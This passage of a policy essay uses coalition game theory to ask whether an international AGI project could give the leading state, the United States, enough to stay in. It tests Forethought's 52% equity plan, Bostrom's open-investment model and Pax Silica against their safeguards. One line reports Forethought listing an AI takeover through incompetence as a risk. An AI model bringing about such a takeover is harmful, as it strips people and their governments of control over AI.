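If the threat works, A and B get −31.2 each, the best result in the table for either of them. But once L has left, carrying out the threat would leave each of them 2 worse off than staying together, as the last two rows show. Barrett objects that they would therefore not carry it out.

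In *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, Chander (2003) models coalitions that can merge or break apart freely and care about where they finally end up, not about their immediate payoffs. He concludes that after a departure the remaining players do best to split into single states, and that the coalition of everyone is stable. If A and B split up in the example, each would get 2 less than as a pair for as long as L stayed out, and 4.8 more once L came back.

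This defence works only if L gives in first. L loses 3.4 by staying out while A and B are apart, so it should return if it expects them to stay apart. If it expects them to reunite soon, it may as well wait for the 176.5. Each side has a reason to hold out, and farsightedness alone doesn't determine who will yield.

Other theorists work out the outsiders' behaviour by treating them as a smaller game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention this recursive approach and credit it to Huang and Sjöström and to Kóczy. In the four-state restraint game, it supports Barrett's side. If L leaves, the three followers gain 24 by staying together, which is exactly enough to keep each of them from leaving. If a follower leaves, the other three are the L, A and B of the earlier example, who can also reach a stable agreement. So the remaining three stay together in each case, the demands total 72, and the core is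 empty. Chander's players would reach a different result because they would be willing to give up the smaller agreement temporarily to get the larger one back.

Chander and Tulkens also discuss a theory by Eric Maskin in which the coalition of all players doesn't form, even though it would be efficient. One of Maskin's axioms allows any player to break off communication with others during negotiations. Chander and Tulkens suspect that this axiom already implies the result, and they report that Maskin agreed the full coalition would form without it. The axiom could fit states, which sometimes stop talking to each other.

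Gamma doesn't deal with every kind of free riding. Chander and Tulkens admit that a country can join the treaty and understate its harm to pay less, since the transfer rule charges it in proportion to the harm it declares. Suppose L, whose true marginal harm is 1, says it doesn't fear the race at all. It would then pay none of the cost of restraint and get its own cost of 7.5 refunded. The states would agree on a slowdown of 7 units instead of 10. L would gain 7, about twice the 3.4 it gains by being honest, and each follower's gain would fall from 6.8 to 4.25. Governments and AI companies disagree so much about the size of the danger that L's claim would be hard to disprove.

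### Tulkens's attempted reconciliation

Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game*, tried to show that the two kinds of stability are compatible by looking for divisions that pass both tests. Such a division would be in the gamma-core and would give each country at least what it could get by leaving on its own while all the others stayed together.

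A division can pass both tests only if those individual demands add up to no more than the whole agreement is worth. In the three-state game, they do. The transfers give L slightly too little, but if L gained 4.4 and each follower gained 6.3, nobody would want to leave, whether the others split up or stayed together. With four states, the demands add up to 72 but the agreement is worth only 55.5, so no division can pass both tests.

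Tulkens claims that when the demands fit, a division that passes both tests always exists. This is easy to check with three states, because a single state's demand and the worth of the other two both come from the same outcome, and no outcome can total more than full cooperation. With four or more states, the Bondareva–Shapley test also includes timetables in which a state spends some of its time alone and the rest in overlapping coalitions. In a short appendix, Tulkens says that Helm's averaging argument still works after the individual demands have gone up, but doesn't show why it would. Helm's argument relied on a lone state facing outsiders who didn't restrain themselves, but in this case the outsiders do restrain themselves.

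Even if the claim is right, much of the disagreement remains, as Tulkens partly accepts. The paper describes the games with internally stable agreements as a narrower class than those with a gamma-core. It also reports that Eyckmans and Finus found no internally stable agreement among all six regions of the climate model that Eyckmans and Tulkens had used. In that model, the transfers had put the efficient agreement in the gamma-core. So whether a treaty among the six regions is stable depends on what the other five do after one leaves.

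### Which prediction fits AGI?

None of this research is about AI, and it doesn't show how states would regroup after the leader quit an AGI project. We have to infer that from their incentives, which seem to differ between capability and restraint.

For capability, delta looks more plausible. In the example, A and B get 15 together and 4 apart, so splitting up would cost them 11. In the climate game they could at least hope that splitting up would bring the free rider back. Here it would raise the leader's payoff from 75 to 90, so it would reward L for leaving. Chander and Tulkens's argument for gamma doesn't carry over to this case. (Whether the followers could afford a serious project is another matter.)

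Restraint is harder to judge. The leader is a large player, so by Chander and Tulkens's reasoning the followers shouldn't tolerate its departure. But Chander's defence of the threat assumes the leader has time to suffer and come back. If L built AGI two years after leaving, A and B might have spent those two years racing each other without bringing L back. Climate policy also offers some evidence against gamma. When the US left the Paris Agreement in 2020, the other members carried on without it. However, that agreement lets each country set its own target, so staying in demanded little of them.

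The followers might still stop holding back, even without meaning to threaten anyone. If the danger comes mostly from whoever is furthest ahead, their restraint makes them little safer while the leader is racing. If they dropped it, the leader would have no restraint to free ride on. The most likely reaction may therefore be that the followers abandon most of their restraint and pool their efforts to build AGI, though this is a guess. Both numerical games have a core if the followers react this way. But a united project might race less hard than two separate ones, because its members would take account of the harm to each other, and the leader could then still partly free ride.

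The leader would also try to stop the followers from uniting. It gets 75 against a united rival but could make 92 with one follower, so it could offer A up to 17 to join it. A's half of the rival project is worth only 7.5. B would be left with 1 without A, so it could offer A up to 14 to stay. The leader could then offer 15 and still keep 77. The united front on which delta is based would probably survive only if A and B had committed to it before the leader could approach them one at a time.

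## Do current proposals offer the leading state more than it could get alone?

In the games so far, the leader could get 90 alone, a number chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody appears to have estimated the real value for the United States, or for its allies if they built AGI without it. Analysts have published many figures on spending, chips and costs, but these are too rough to show whether the core is empty. A few writers have also proposed how to divide ownership, in enough detail that their proposals can be tested.

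### What the United States could do alone

The US lead in AI looks much larger on some measures than on others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, but notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at over $300 billion for US companies and nearly $100 billion for China, a ratio of about 3 to 1. It also reports that in October 2025 the US had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined.

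The gap in results seems smaller. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, counts 59 notable AI models from the US in 2025 and 35 from China. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are close to the frontier. According to the *Blueprint*, such open models trailed the best closed ones by more than six months overall, but by as little as three months in some capabilities. A newsletter post from Forethought calls it "genuinely unclear" which of the two countries will develop superintelligence first.

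The US also relies on its allies. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply its AI industry with lithography machines, optics, wafers, memory chips and other things it needs. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker.

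### What the followers could build together

Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model of their own. He says his numbers could be off by a lot but are probably the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
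| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The *Blueprint* is much more optimistic. It argues that mid-sized economies could reach the frontier by pooling their resources, and projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's total is more than 20 times the cost of that cluster, mostly because it covers a whole programme. A developer also needs computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that do much of its coding, and it has to pay researchers enough to leave American companies. The *Blueprint* says that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment, so its lower figures show that the followers could afford a large model but not that they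 could compete.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on the US for security and the US could offer any of them a better deal to stay out. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch if things went well, but he doesn't expect governments to pay for it.

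So far they have funded much less. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares this €30 billion with the more than $700 billion that five US companies may spend in 2026. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. That is less than 1% of the 3 million in Leicht's plan, although Noetra's chips are a newer generation.

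Neither a new AI partnership between European companies nor Project Tapestry is close to a rival AGI programme. In December 2026, eight European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Siemens, promised to work together on AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, and 80 companies proposed about 30 further projects worth just over €3 billion. Project Tapestry lets organisations in different countries train models together without pooling their data. AI Alliance's press release *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports two proofs of concept across four sites.

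### Why none of these figures is a worth

A coalition's worth is its payoff after costs, and spending is one of those costs. The $700 billion in spending shows that some companies expect AI to be profitable, but not how profitable, and part of any profit will go to foreign shareholders. To estimate the payoff from a count of chips or a lead in months, we would also need to know how likely the US is to build AGI and what it would gain by being first.

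Leicht's $500 billion is the cost of an attempt, which could fail. With a 30% chance of success, the followers would break even only if success were worth about $1.7 trillion. (The 30% is made up, as are the other numbers in this section's calculations that have no named source.) The closest thing to an estimate of the payoff is the French presidency's claim that the eight European companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the EU's GDP by 2030–2035. But GDP measures output before subtracting what it cost to produce, and the projects include chips for cars and low-emission aircraft.

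Each side's payoff also depends on whether the other keeps trading with it. Leicht's project would run on American chips, and the US government could stop Nvidia from selling them. An American project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and probably Korean memory chips. So the US could do very well alone, but much less well if its allies stopped selling it what it needs.

### Testing Forethought's 52%

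Forethought's plan of January 2026 is the most detailed proposal for a joint project. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The plan reserves 10% for all states "in good standing", which mainly means states that don't train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

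Suppose every shareholder pays the same share of the costs as it gets of the revenue. The US then receives 52% of the project's net value, meaning its value after costs. On money alone, it gains by joining only if

0.52 × (net value of the joint project) ≥ (net value of going alone),

so the joint project has to be worth at least 1/0.52, or 1.92 times, what the US could make by itself. (The shares for states in good standing seem to be free, in which case the US would put in about 58% of the money for 52% of the revenue. This raises the threshold slightly if costs are small compared with the value of AGI.)

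That is a demanding condition. In the earlier game, the joint project was worth 100 and the leader could make 90 alone, a ratio of only 1.11. Under this plan the US would get 52, which is 38 less than it could make alone. A division of 92, 4 and 4 could still be in the core, as it was in that game, if the followers could make only 5 together. The US would need a much larger share of the profits than this plan gives it.

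The US share of the gains depends heavily on the price of the 23%. If buyers pay only their share of the costs, they get 23% of the net value. The draft treaty seems to provide for this, since it makes each investor's profit proportional to its investment. But if buyers pay what the shares are expected to be worth, they make no profit on average, and all the net value goes to the holders of the other 77%. The US would then get 52/77 of it, or about 68%, and the project would need to be worth only 1.48 times the solo effort.

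Risk can lower the threshold further. Suppose the US thinks that going alone has a 30% chance of leaving it with nothing, and that a joint project would cut this to 10%. The joint prize, if all goes well, then has to be 0.7/(0.52 × 0.9), or about 1.5, times the solo prize. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates of the risk.

| Chance of total loss alone | Chance of total loss jointly | Multiple needed if the 23% sells at cost | Multiple needed if it sells at full value |
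|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| 15% | 10% | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 10% | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 15% | 2.04 | 1.57 |

Even if the joint project cut the risk to a third, it would have to be worth 1.5 times as much as the solo one for the US to gain by joining, at least if the 23% sells at cost. But this treats a total loss as the US getting nothing, when a catastrophe could also destroy things it already has. If those losses were 1.2 times as large as the gains from a safe solo success, the threshold in the third row would fall to about 1, and the US would have reason to join a project no more valuable than its own.

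The last row of the table applies if the joint project is more dangerous than a solo one. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, since it lists an AI takeover caused by incompetence among the ways a more bureaucratic project could go wrong.

The division also has to satisfy the other states. Suppose the joint project is worth 200 and the US could make 100 alone. The US would get 104, so it would join, and the other eight founders would get 30 between them. If those eight could make more than 30 together without the US, they would leave. France could be a particular problem because it isn't a founder and would have to buy its way in, but it would probably be central to any rival European project.

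Some members might also get more than they add, which no stable division allows. An even split of the 15% would give New Zealand almost 2% of the project, and New Zealand seems unlikely to add that much. Forethought includes it because the Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing secrets.

China would have the opposite complaint. Half of the 10% for states in good standing is split equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get a little under 1% of the project in return for giving up its own frontier models. It could buy a larger share, but the plan relies mostly on excluding uncooperative states from trade in AI.

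### What else the US would gain

Forethought doesn't expect the US to join for the equity alone, and the first benefit it lists is sharing the cost. But if the US pays 52% of the costs and gets 52% of the revenue, it ends up with 52% of the profit, whereas alone it would keep all of it. Sharing costs therefore helps only if the US couldn't raise the money by itself or wanted to spread its risk.

A joint project could eventually offer the leading state money it couldn't raise alone. Forethought predicts that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it wants the joint project to fund runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Individual governments might struggle to pay for runs that large. But US companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so money doesn't yet look like the main constraint.

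Talent and supplies are more promising. The *Blueprint* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, though many of those who come from elsewhere presumably live in the US now and might not want to leave. Under Forethought's plan, foreign researchers would have less reason to worry that they were helping one country dominate their own. American researchers who are reluctant to work for a government project might also be more willing to join and to accept strict security.

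The US would be first in line for advanced chips, and its partners could agree to sell the best ones only to the joint project. With guaranteed demand, ASML and TSMC might expand production faster. These benefits could make the joint project much more valuable than a solo one, but the US could try to get many of them through ordinary contracts, without giving up 48% of the equity.

Votes are proportional to equity, so with 52% the US could make most decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the US would need at least five of the other eight to agree. But it could block any major decision by itself, because the others would have only 48% of the votes.

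Forethought concludes that the demands on the US "are not particularly onerous". That seems right for everyday control, but a leader would probably be least willing to share the decision about when to deploy AGI. The plan also gives the followers ways to stop the US from seizing the project, which would make it harder for the US to change its mind later.

### Threats that would lower the solo option

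The other way to make 52% attractive is to make going alone worse. Forethought lists several things other countries could threaten to do:

- stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines to the US, or supply China instead;
- ban their citizens from working on American AI projects;
- close their markets to American AI;
- build their own AGI;
- in extreme cases, attack data centres or go to war.

If the joint project is worth 100 and the US could make 90 alone, these threats have to lower the expected value of going alone to 52. Suppose a complete boycott would cut that value to 20. The US would accept 52 only if it thought the chance of a boycott was at least 54%. On money alone, the threats would therefore have to be quite credible, because the US would be giving up a lot. Forethought suggests that they might not need to be very credible, on the grounds that the US would be giving up so little.

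This is difficult because a boycott would hurt the countries that imposed it. ASML would lose major customers, and the Dutch government would risk American retaliation. The US might reasonably doubt that anyone would carry out the threat, as with the threat to break up a climate treaty. Leicht would use the same leverage for a much smaller goal. His coalition would restrict supplies only if the US stopped it from buying chips, and he hopes Nvidia would then lobby the US government to let it keep selling them. Brookings opposes using these supplies as leverage at all, because that could provoke the confrontation the followers want to avoid.

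In the newsletter post, Forethought takes a harder line, advising the followers against building their own frontier AI and arguing that they should be ready to side with China if the US denies them access. This threat could be more effective than a boycott alone, because the US would lose suppliers while its main rival gained them. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside what governments currently consider.

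### Selling shares at the market price

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies should build AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy their shares. In one version, a single American company, AGI Corp, builds it. Foreign governments, including rivals of the US, could invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

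This passes the money test much more easily. Suppose American owners sell 48% of the company to foreigners for what it is expected to be worth. They keep 52% of the future profits and get the value of the other 48% in cash, so on average they break even even if foreign investment adds nothing to the company's value. If the market undervalued AGI and the shares sold for half their true value, Americans would keep the equivalent of 76% of the company. Foreign investment would then have to make the company 1.32 times as valuable for them to break even, which is still well below 1.92.

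The US government would mostly give up options, by promising not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. It could still regulate the company, tax it normally and restrict exports of dangerous systems. The design can also separate profits from control. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry one vote, some carry 10 and some carry 1,000. Forethought's project could use similar shares to give the US most of the profits and its partners enough votes to protect themselves.

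The followers would gain less than under Forethought's plan, because they would pay full price for their shares. The shares would still be useful as insurance, since they would pay out most if AGI made the US far richer than everyone else. Buying them wouldn't stop a country from running its own AGI programme, so the followers could still fall back on a joint programme.

The US can easily accept this arrangement because it changes so little, but that is also its main weakness. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", since foreigners can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta. He accepts that rival states might continue their own projects even if they had invested heavily in the American one. Foreign shareholdings might make them race a little less hard, but not enough to end the race at present. The US would therefore get little of the extra safety that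 could justify a joint project.

### Access without ownership

The US government is currently making its allies a different offer through Pax Silica, an initiative begun in 2025 that brings countries together to secure the supplies needed for AI. In November 2026, countries including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the US State Department as saying that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone". (SI stands for superintelligence, the government's preferred term for AI.) The terms it reports cover protecting supply chains and encouraging investment, but don't include a share in American AI companies or a vote on what they build.

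The US could easily prefer this to going alone. It keeps its companies, sells their products abroad and gets more secure supplies. It gains as long as those supplies are worth more than what it promises in return.

The followers might do reasonably well too. Forethought's newsletter argues that AI companies may capture only a small part of the value that AI creates, because using AI also takes factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the US. If so, reliable access to AI at a fair price could be worth more to Germany or Japan than a few per cent of an AGI project.

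Reliable access is hard to guarantee. In June 2026 a US order required the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht argues that the government hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies. The value of access to a follower depends on how often it is likely to be cut off and whether that would happen when AGI mattered most.

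US policy may also be making it harder for the followers to fall back on a joint project of their own. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026. The draft warned countries that joining Pax Silica was incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The obvious target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent project by US allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

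Separate deals have a similar effect. The Emirates and the US plan a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Chatham House says the Emirates traded full technological independence for privileged access. Leicht expects the US to use such offers to break up any allied project, perhaps by promising Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls.

The followers have made some attempts to coordinate. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU in calling for controls on frontier AI, but Britain didn't sign, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In *The Future's Not Set*, a blog post replying to Leicht, guywj suggests that such countries should pool their leverage over supplies and bargain for access to frontier AI. If the coalition fell apart, they would find that out without having spent $500 billion on a model.

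US policy towards China has been less consistent. In 2025 the government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips there, then reversed the decision. Leicht thinks the US might even allow exports to China while blocking them to an allied project, partly because it fears that restrictions would push China to develop its own chips. Every advanced chip sold to China presumably reduces slightly what the US could gain by going alone, so the government doesn't seem to put protecting its lead above all other goals.

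### Would a confident leader refuse?

A leader that expects to win will find these arguments less persuasive. Suppose AGI is worth the same to whichever project builds it first, and the loser gets nothing. If the US has a 50% chance of beating China alone, a 52% share is worth having only if the joint project has more than a 96% chance of winning. If the US has more than a 52% chance alone, even a joint project that was certain to win would be worth less to it than going alone. To attract such a leader, the plan has to offer something besides a better chance of winning, such as a safer or more valuable AGI.

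The case for refusing is strongest if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project would be more powerful relative to the rest of the world if progress were faster, lasted longer and depended less on outsiders. In that case the US might expect to get nearly everything alone, so a joint project couldn't be worth almost twice as much.

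Forethought replies that the other countries would see this coming too. If they thought that AGI was close and would leave them powerless, they might carry out threats that look absurd today. A US government that believed in an intelligence explosion would therefore expect to gain more from winning but also to face more resistance. Which effect is larger probably depends on timing. A chip boycott can do a lot of damage while the US still needs new chips, but much less once it has enough to finish.

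Money may also be the wrong measure. The 1.92 test assumes that the whole prize is worth nearly twice as much to the US as 52% of it. If AGI made everyone enormously rich, the second half might hardly matter. Bostrom gives the example that owning either 1,000 galaxies or 10 solar systems would satisfy most of what people want for themselves. Suppose the US considered 52% of AGI to be 95% as good as all of it. It would then join a project worth no more than its own if doing so cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 10%, or even from 15% to 10%.

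But as Bostrom also notes, some goals depend on having more than others do. Military power is the obvious example. A government that wanted AGI mainly to stay ahead of its rivals wouldn't consider 52% nearly as good as 100%, and it might not consider any shared project better than winning alone.

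## Would the bargain last as the leader's solo option grows?

A US government that accepted 52% at the start might regret it a few years later, once the project had brought it close enough to AGI to finish alone. The core doesn't cover this case, because it applies to agreements that become binding once every group of states has accepted them. No court can make sovereign states keep such an agreement, so for the agreement to last, each state has to prefer staying at every date.

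### A promise of 70

Suppose the joint project is worth 100 throughout and pays out only at the end. The states agree that L will get 70, and A and B 30 between them. L's solo option is 60 when they sign, but it rises to 80 and then to 95 as the project advances. Meanwhile A and B's joint fall-back shrinks, because they have handed chips and researchers over to the project. A follower alone can make nothing, and L gains nothing from keeping just one of them. (The numbers in this section's games are made up.)

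| | At signing | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's solo option | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| A and B's joint fall-back | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| L's share in a stable division | 60–90 | 80–93 | 95–96 |
| A and B's share between them | 10–40 | 7–20 | 4–5 |

A stable division exists at every date, but no single division is stable at all three. Promising L 70 is enough to keep it in the project at the start. At the second date L could get 80 by leaving, and A and B would rather raise its share to 80 than lose it, since they would keep 20 instead of the 7 they would get without it. At the third date they would have to raise L's share again, to at least 95, which would leave them with 4 or 5 instead of the original 30.

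If A and B see this coming, they won't join, because they could make 10 by themselves at the start. L then gets 60 instead of 70, so its inability to keep a promise hurts L too. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

It matters why the solo option rises. If L could have reached 95 without the project just by working longer, its solo option would have been close to 95 from the start, because that figure includes what L would gain years after leaving. The problem comes from a rise that nobody foresaw or that the project itself causes, for instance by giving L's engineers the followers' chips and methods.

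### Recomputing the transfers at every date

Climate economists face a similar problem, because carbon dioxide builds up over decades and governments can reconsider a treaty at any time. In an earlier dynamic version of the Chander–Tulkens transfers, countries negotiated once and then kept to the deal throughout. In *Transfers to sustain dynamic core-theoretic cooperation in international stock pollutant control*, Germain, Toint and colleagues (2003) instead let countries decide in each period whether to cooperate, given the pollution they have inherited. Each period's payments have to make cooperation worthwhile for every coalition.

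The calculation runs backwards:

1. In the last period there is no future to worry about, so the ordinary transfer rule applies. For each level of pollution that countries might inherit, it gives payments that make every coalition at least as well off cooperating.
2. In the period before that, countries expect those payments to secure cooperation in the last period whatever they do now. A country's fall-back is therefore to act alone now and cooperate afterwards. The transfers divide the extra gain from cooperating now as well.
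3. The same step then gives the transfers for each earlier period, back to the first.

At every date, country i gets

f_i + s_i · (W − F),

where f_i is its fall-back payoff from that date on, F is the sum of all the fall-back payoffs, W is the total under the efficient plan, and s_i is the country's share of the marginal harm, counting future harm too. For example, in the first racing game L got 175.9 with the transfers and 172.5 without an agreement. If that game ran for two years and nothing carried over, L's fall-back in the first year would be 172.5 + 175.9, and cooperating in the first year as well would bring it another 3.4.

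A coalition that leaves also leaves for only one period, and the outsiders act separately during that period, as under the gamma assumption. Germain and colleagues prove that no coalition gains by leaving if harm is proportional to the stock of pollution. If harm rises more and more steeply with the stock, they need two further conditions. Each country's future costs, after transfers, must also rise more and more steeply with the stock, and the members of a departing coalition must together spend at least as much on cutting emissions as they would in the fall-back. The second condition is plausible, because a coalition always emits less in total than its members would separately, but it isn't guaranteed.

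They tried the method on a climate model with three regions. In the first decade, the efficient plan without payments would leave China $12.8 billion worse off than its fall-back, in 1990 dollars. With a payment of $17.3 billion, China ends up $4.5 billion better off than its fall-back. A century later the payment has fallen to $10.2 billion, and the poorer "rest of the world" region, which paid at first, has begun to receive a little. This is a weak test of the coalition part of the theorem, because no pair of regions would have gained by leaving even without payments.

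In these calculations the countries' economies don't respond to the agreement. *Dynamic Core-Theoretic Cooperation in a Two-Dimensional International Environmental Model* (Germain, Tulkens and Magnus, 2009) lets countries invest as well as pollute, so each country's strength depends on the capital it has built up. The paper again proves that no coalition wants to leave at any date, though only for proportional harm.

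That result doesn't cover a leader that keeps getting stronger. In the paper's equations, inherited capital raises a country's payoff by the same amount whether or not it cooperates, so a country that grows rich doesn't shrink the gain from cooperation or leave less of it for the others. L's growing strength does shrink that gain, because it raises the value of L's solo option while the joint total stays at 100.

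If the states apply the same formula in the AGI example, A and B would lose as L's solo option grows. Suppose L's share of the harm is one fifth, as in the racing game. L would get its solo option plus a fifth of whatever the project adds, which comes to 68 at signing, 84 at the second date and 96 at the third. Each division is stable when the states make it, but A and B's combined share falls from 32 to 16 and then to 4, and they would still have done better to stay out and make 10.

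Recomputing also gives L a reason to waste money. Every point it adds to its solo option brings it another 0.8 at the followers' expense, so L would spend up to 0.8 on a duplicate laboratory or a private stock of chips that raised that option by 1, even if this did nothing for the project.

The climate model also fits AGI badly in assuming that a country that leaves will return in the next period. This makes sense for emissions, because countries can always gain by cutting future emissions together. But a leader that left a joint project to finish AGI might succeed before the next round of talks, and then it would have little reason to return.

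### Paying before the option rises

L can give the followers their full 30 and still keep 70 if it pays most of the 30 early. It can't get back what it has already paid, so at each date it gains by leaving only if it still owes more than leaving would lose it. At the second date L would lose 20 by leaving, so A and B can trust it to pay up to 20 later, and it must have paid them the other 10 by then. At the third date it would lose only 5 by leaving, so it must have paid 25 by then.

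L can't safely pay all 25 on signing, though, because A and B would then have only 5 left to collect and could make 10 by taking the money and leaving. The amount still owed to them must always be at least what they could make without L and no more than L would lose by leaving. L would therefore have to pay in instalments as its solo option grew and A and B handed over their resources.

Even in instalments, the leader would have to pay a lot of money before AGI existed, without knowing whether the project would work. If AGI were worth $10 trillion, the advance payments would come to $2.5 trillion, about three and a half times the $700 billion that five US companies may spend in 2026.

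Paying in chips might be easier. Chips that L sends abroad give the followers something valuable at once and reduce what L could do alone, but they also raise the followers' joint fall-back. At the third date, L's solo option and that fall-back already add up to 99. If a shipment cut L's solo option from 95 to 93 and raised the fall-back from 4 to 8, they would add up to 101 and the core would be empty.

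How much of the followers' share can be deferred until after AGI depends on what L would lose by defaulting. If AGI mainly makes economies grow faster, L will still want trading partners and a reputation for paying its debts, so it may well hand over the profits it promised. If AGI gives L military dominance, the followers will have no way to collect.

### The safeguards in Forethought's plan

Forethought's plan for a joint project is meant to limit the leader's later solo option instead. If it kept that option at 70 or below, the original promise would last without advance payments. If the option grew only to 80, L would have to pay just 10 in advance.

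As a first safeguard, Forethought proposes that the project encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founding member part of the key. Unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree, or six if there were nine. A forum copy of the plan, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders, the project would set the starting height of a curve (a polynomial of degree five) equal to the key and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because five points fit every possible key.

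The mathematics of dividing the weights is sound, but ordinary chips need the weights unencrypted to run them, so a government that controlled the building might be able to copy them while they were running. It might not even need a copy, because the plan contracts the work out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose staff would know how they had trained the model. If the US kept enough chips and most of those people, it could train another one. Dividing the weights would then delay the US by some months and make it pay for another training run, which could matter a lot in a close race with China and very little otherwise.

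Dividing the weights could also strengthen the followers more than intended. Any six of the eight other founders could unlock the model without the US, and half the project's computing power would be on their territory. The US could block them in a vote, but they would still be able to unlock the model, because the encryption requires only a set number of founders. The followers could therefore achieve more together without the US, perhaps enough that no division of the gains would satisfy every group. The US would presumably insist on a design that always required its part.

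The kill switches would let the leader of any founding country shut down the data centres, in case the US seizes them once AGI exists. This threat is more believable than a chip boycott, because followers whom the US had already cut out would have little left to lose. But the US could disconnect a switch on its own soil if it had time to prepare, and a shutdown wouldn't help if the US had already copied the weights elsewhere. Any one of the nine governments could also threaten a shutdown to get a bigger share.

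The forum copy of the plan concedes that the US might not accept the switches. It credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The US would then keep whatever chips it owned.

Spreading the data centres across countries seems harder to get around than an off switch. Forethought puts half of the project's computing power in the US and half in other founding countries. If finishing AGI took more than half, the US couldn't do it by seizing the project's data centres on its own land. But American companies would still have the chips they use to serve customers. The draft treaty bans members from training models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, but a US government that had decided to leave would ignore the ban and could redirect those chips. To make the solo option much weaker, the safeguard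 would therefore have to cover most of the country's computing power, not just the project's.

Staged equity limits how much investors can lose. Outside members would buy their 23% in stages to fund successive training runs, so they could stop buying if the US began to take over. But shareholders would still pay first and collect profits later, which is the wrong order for the followers. The founders would contribute money, chips and talent while the US still needed them, but would receive most of their reward after it no longer did.

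The draft treaty is also explicitly interim, and members would settle the permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the US were likely to gain strength during the project, the followers would be delaying the main negotiation until they were weakest. Forethought took the idea of an interim agreement from Intelsat, where everyone expected the US to lose strength over the interim period.

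### Anglo-American atomic cooperation

Britain and the US signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), pooling their people and resources might produce an atomic bomb sooner. Each promised never to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. They would share scientific research fully, but would make case-by-case arrangements for sharing information about building and running large plants.

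The US was paying most of the cost, and Britain agreed that the US president would set the terms for any commercial benefits after the war. Britain's later gains therefore depended on American good faith from the start.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a paper by the State Department official Arneson, reports that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. It also records that in November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

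By then the US had its plants and a working bomb, so going alone was much easier than it had been in 1943. Britain had given up atomic work at home during the war and wanted American help to start again. Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had earned this help. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included plans for a plutonium plant. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that Attlee had tried to enlist Canada by urging its prime minister to take a strong position on what the words meant.

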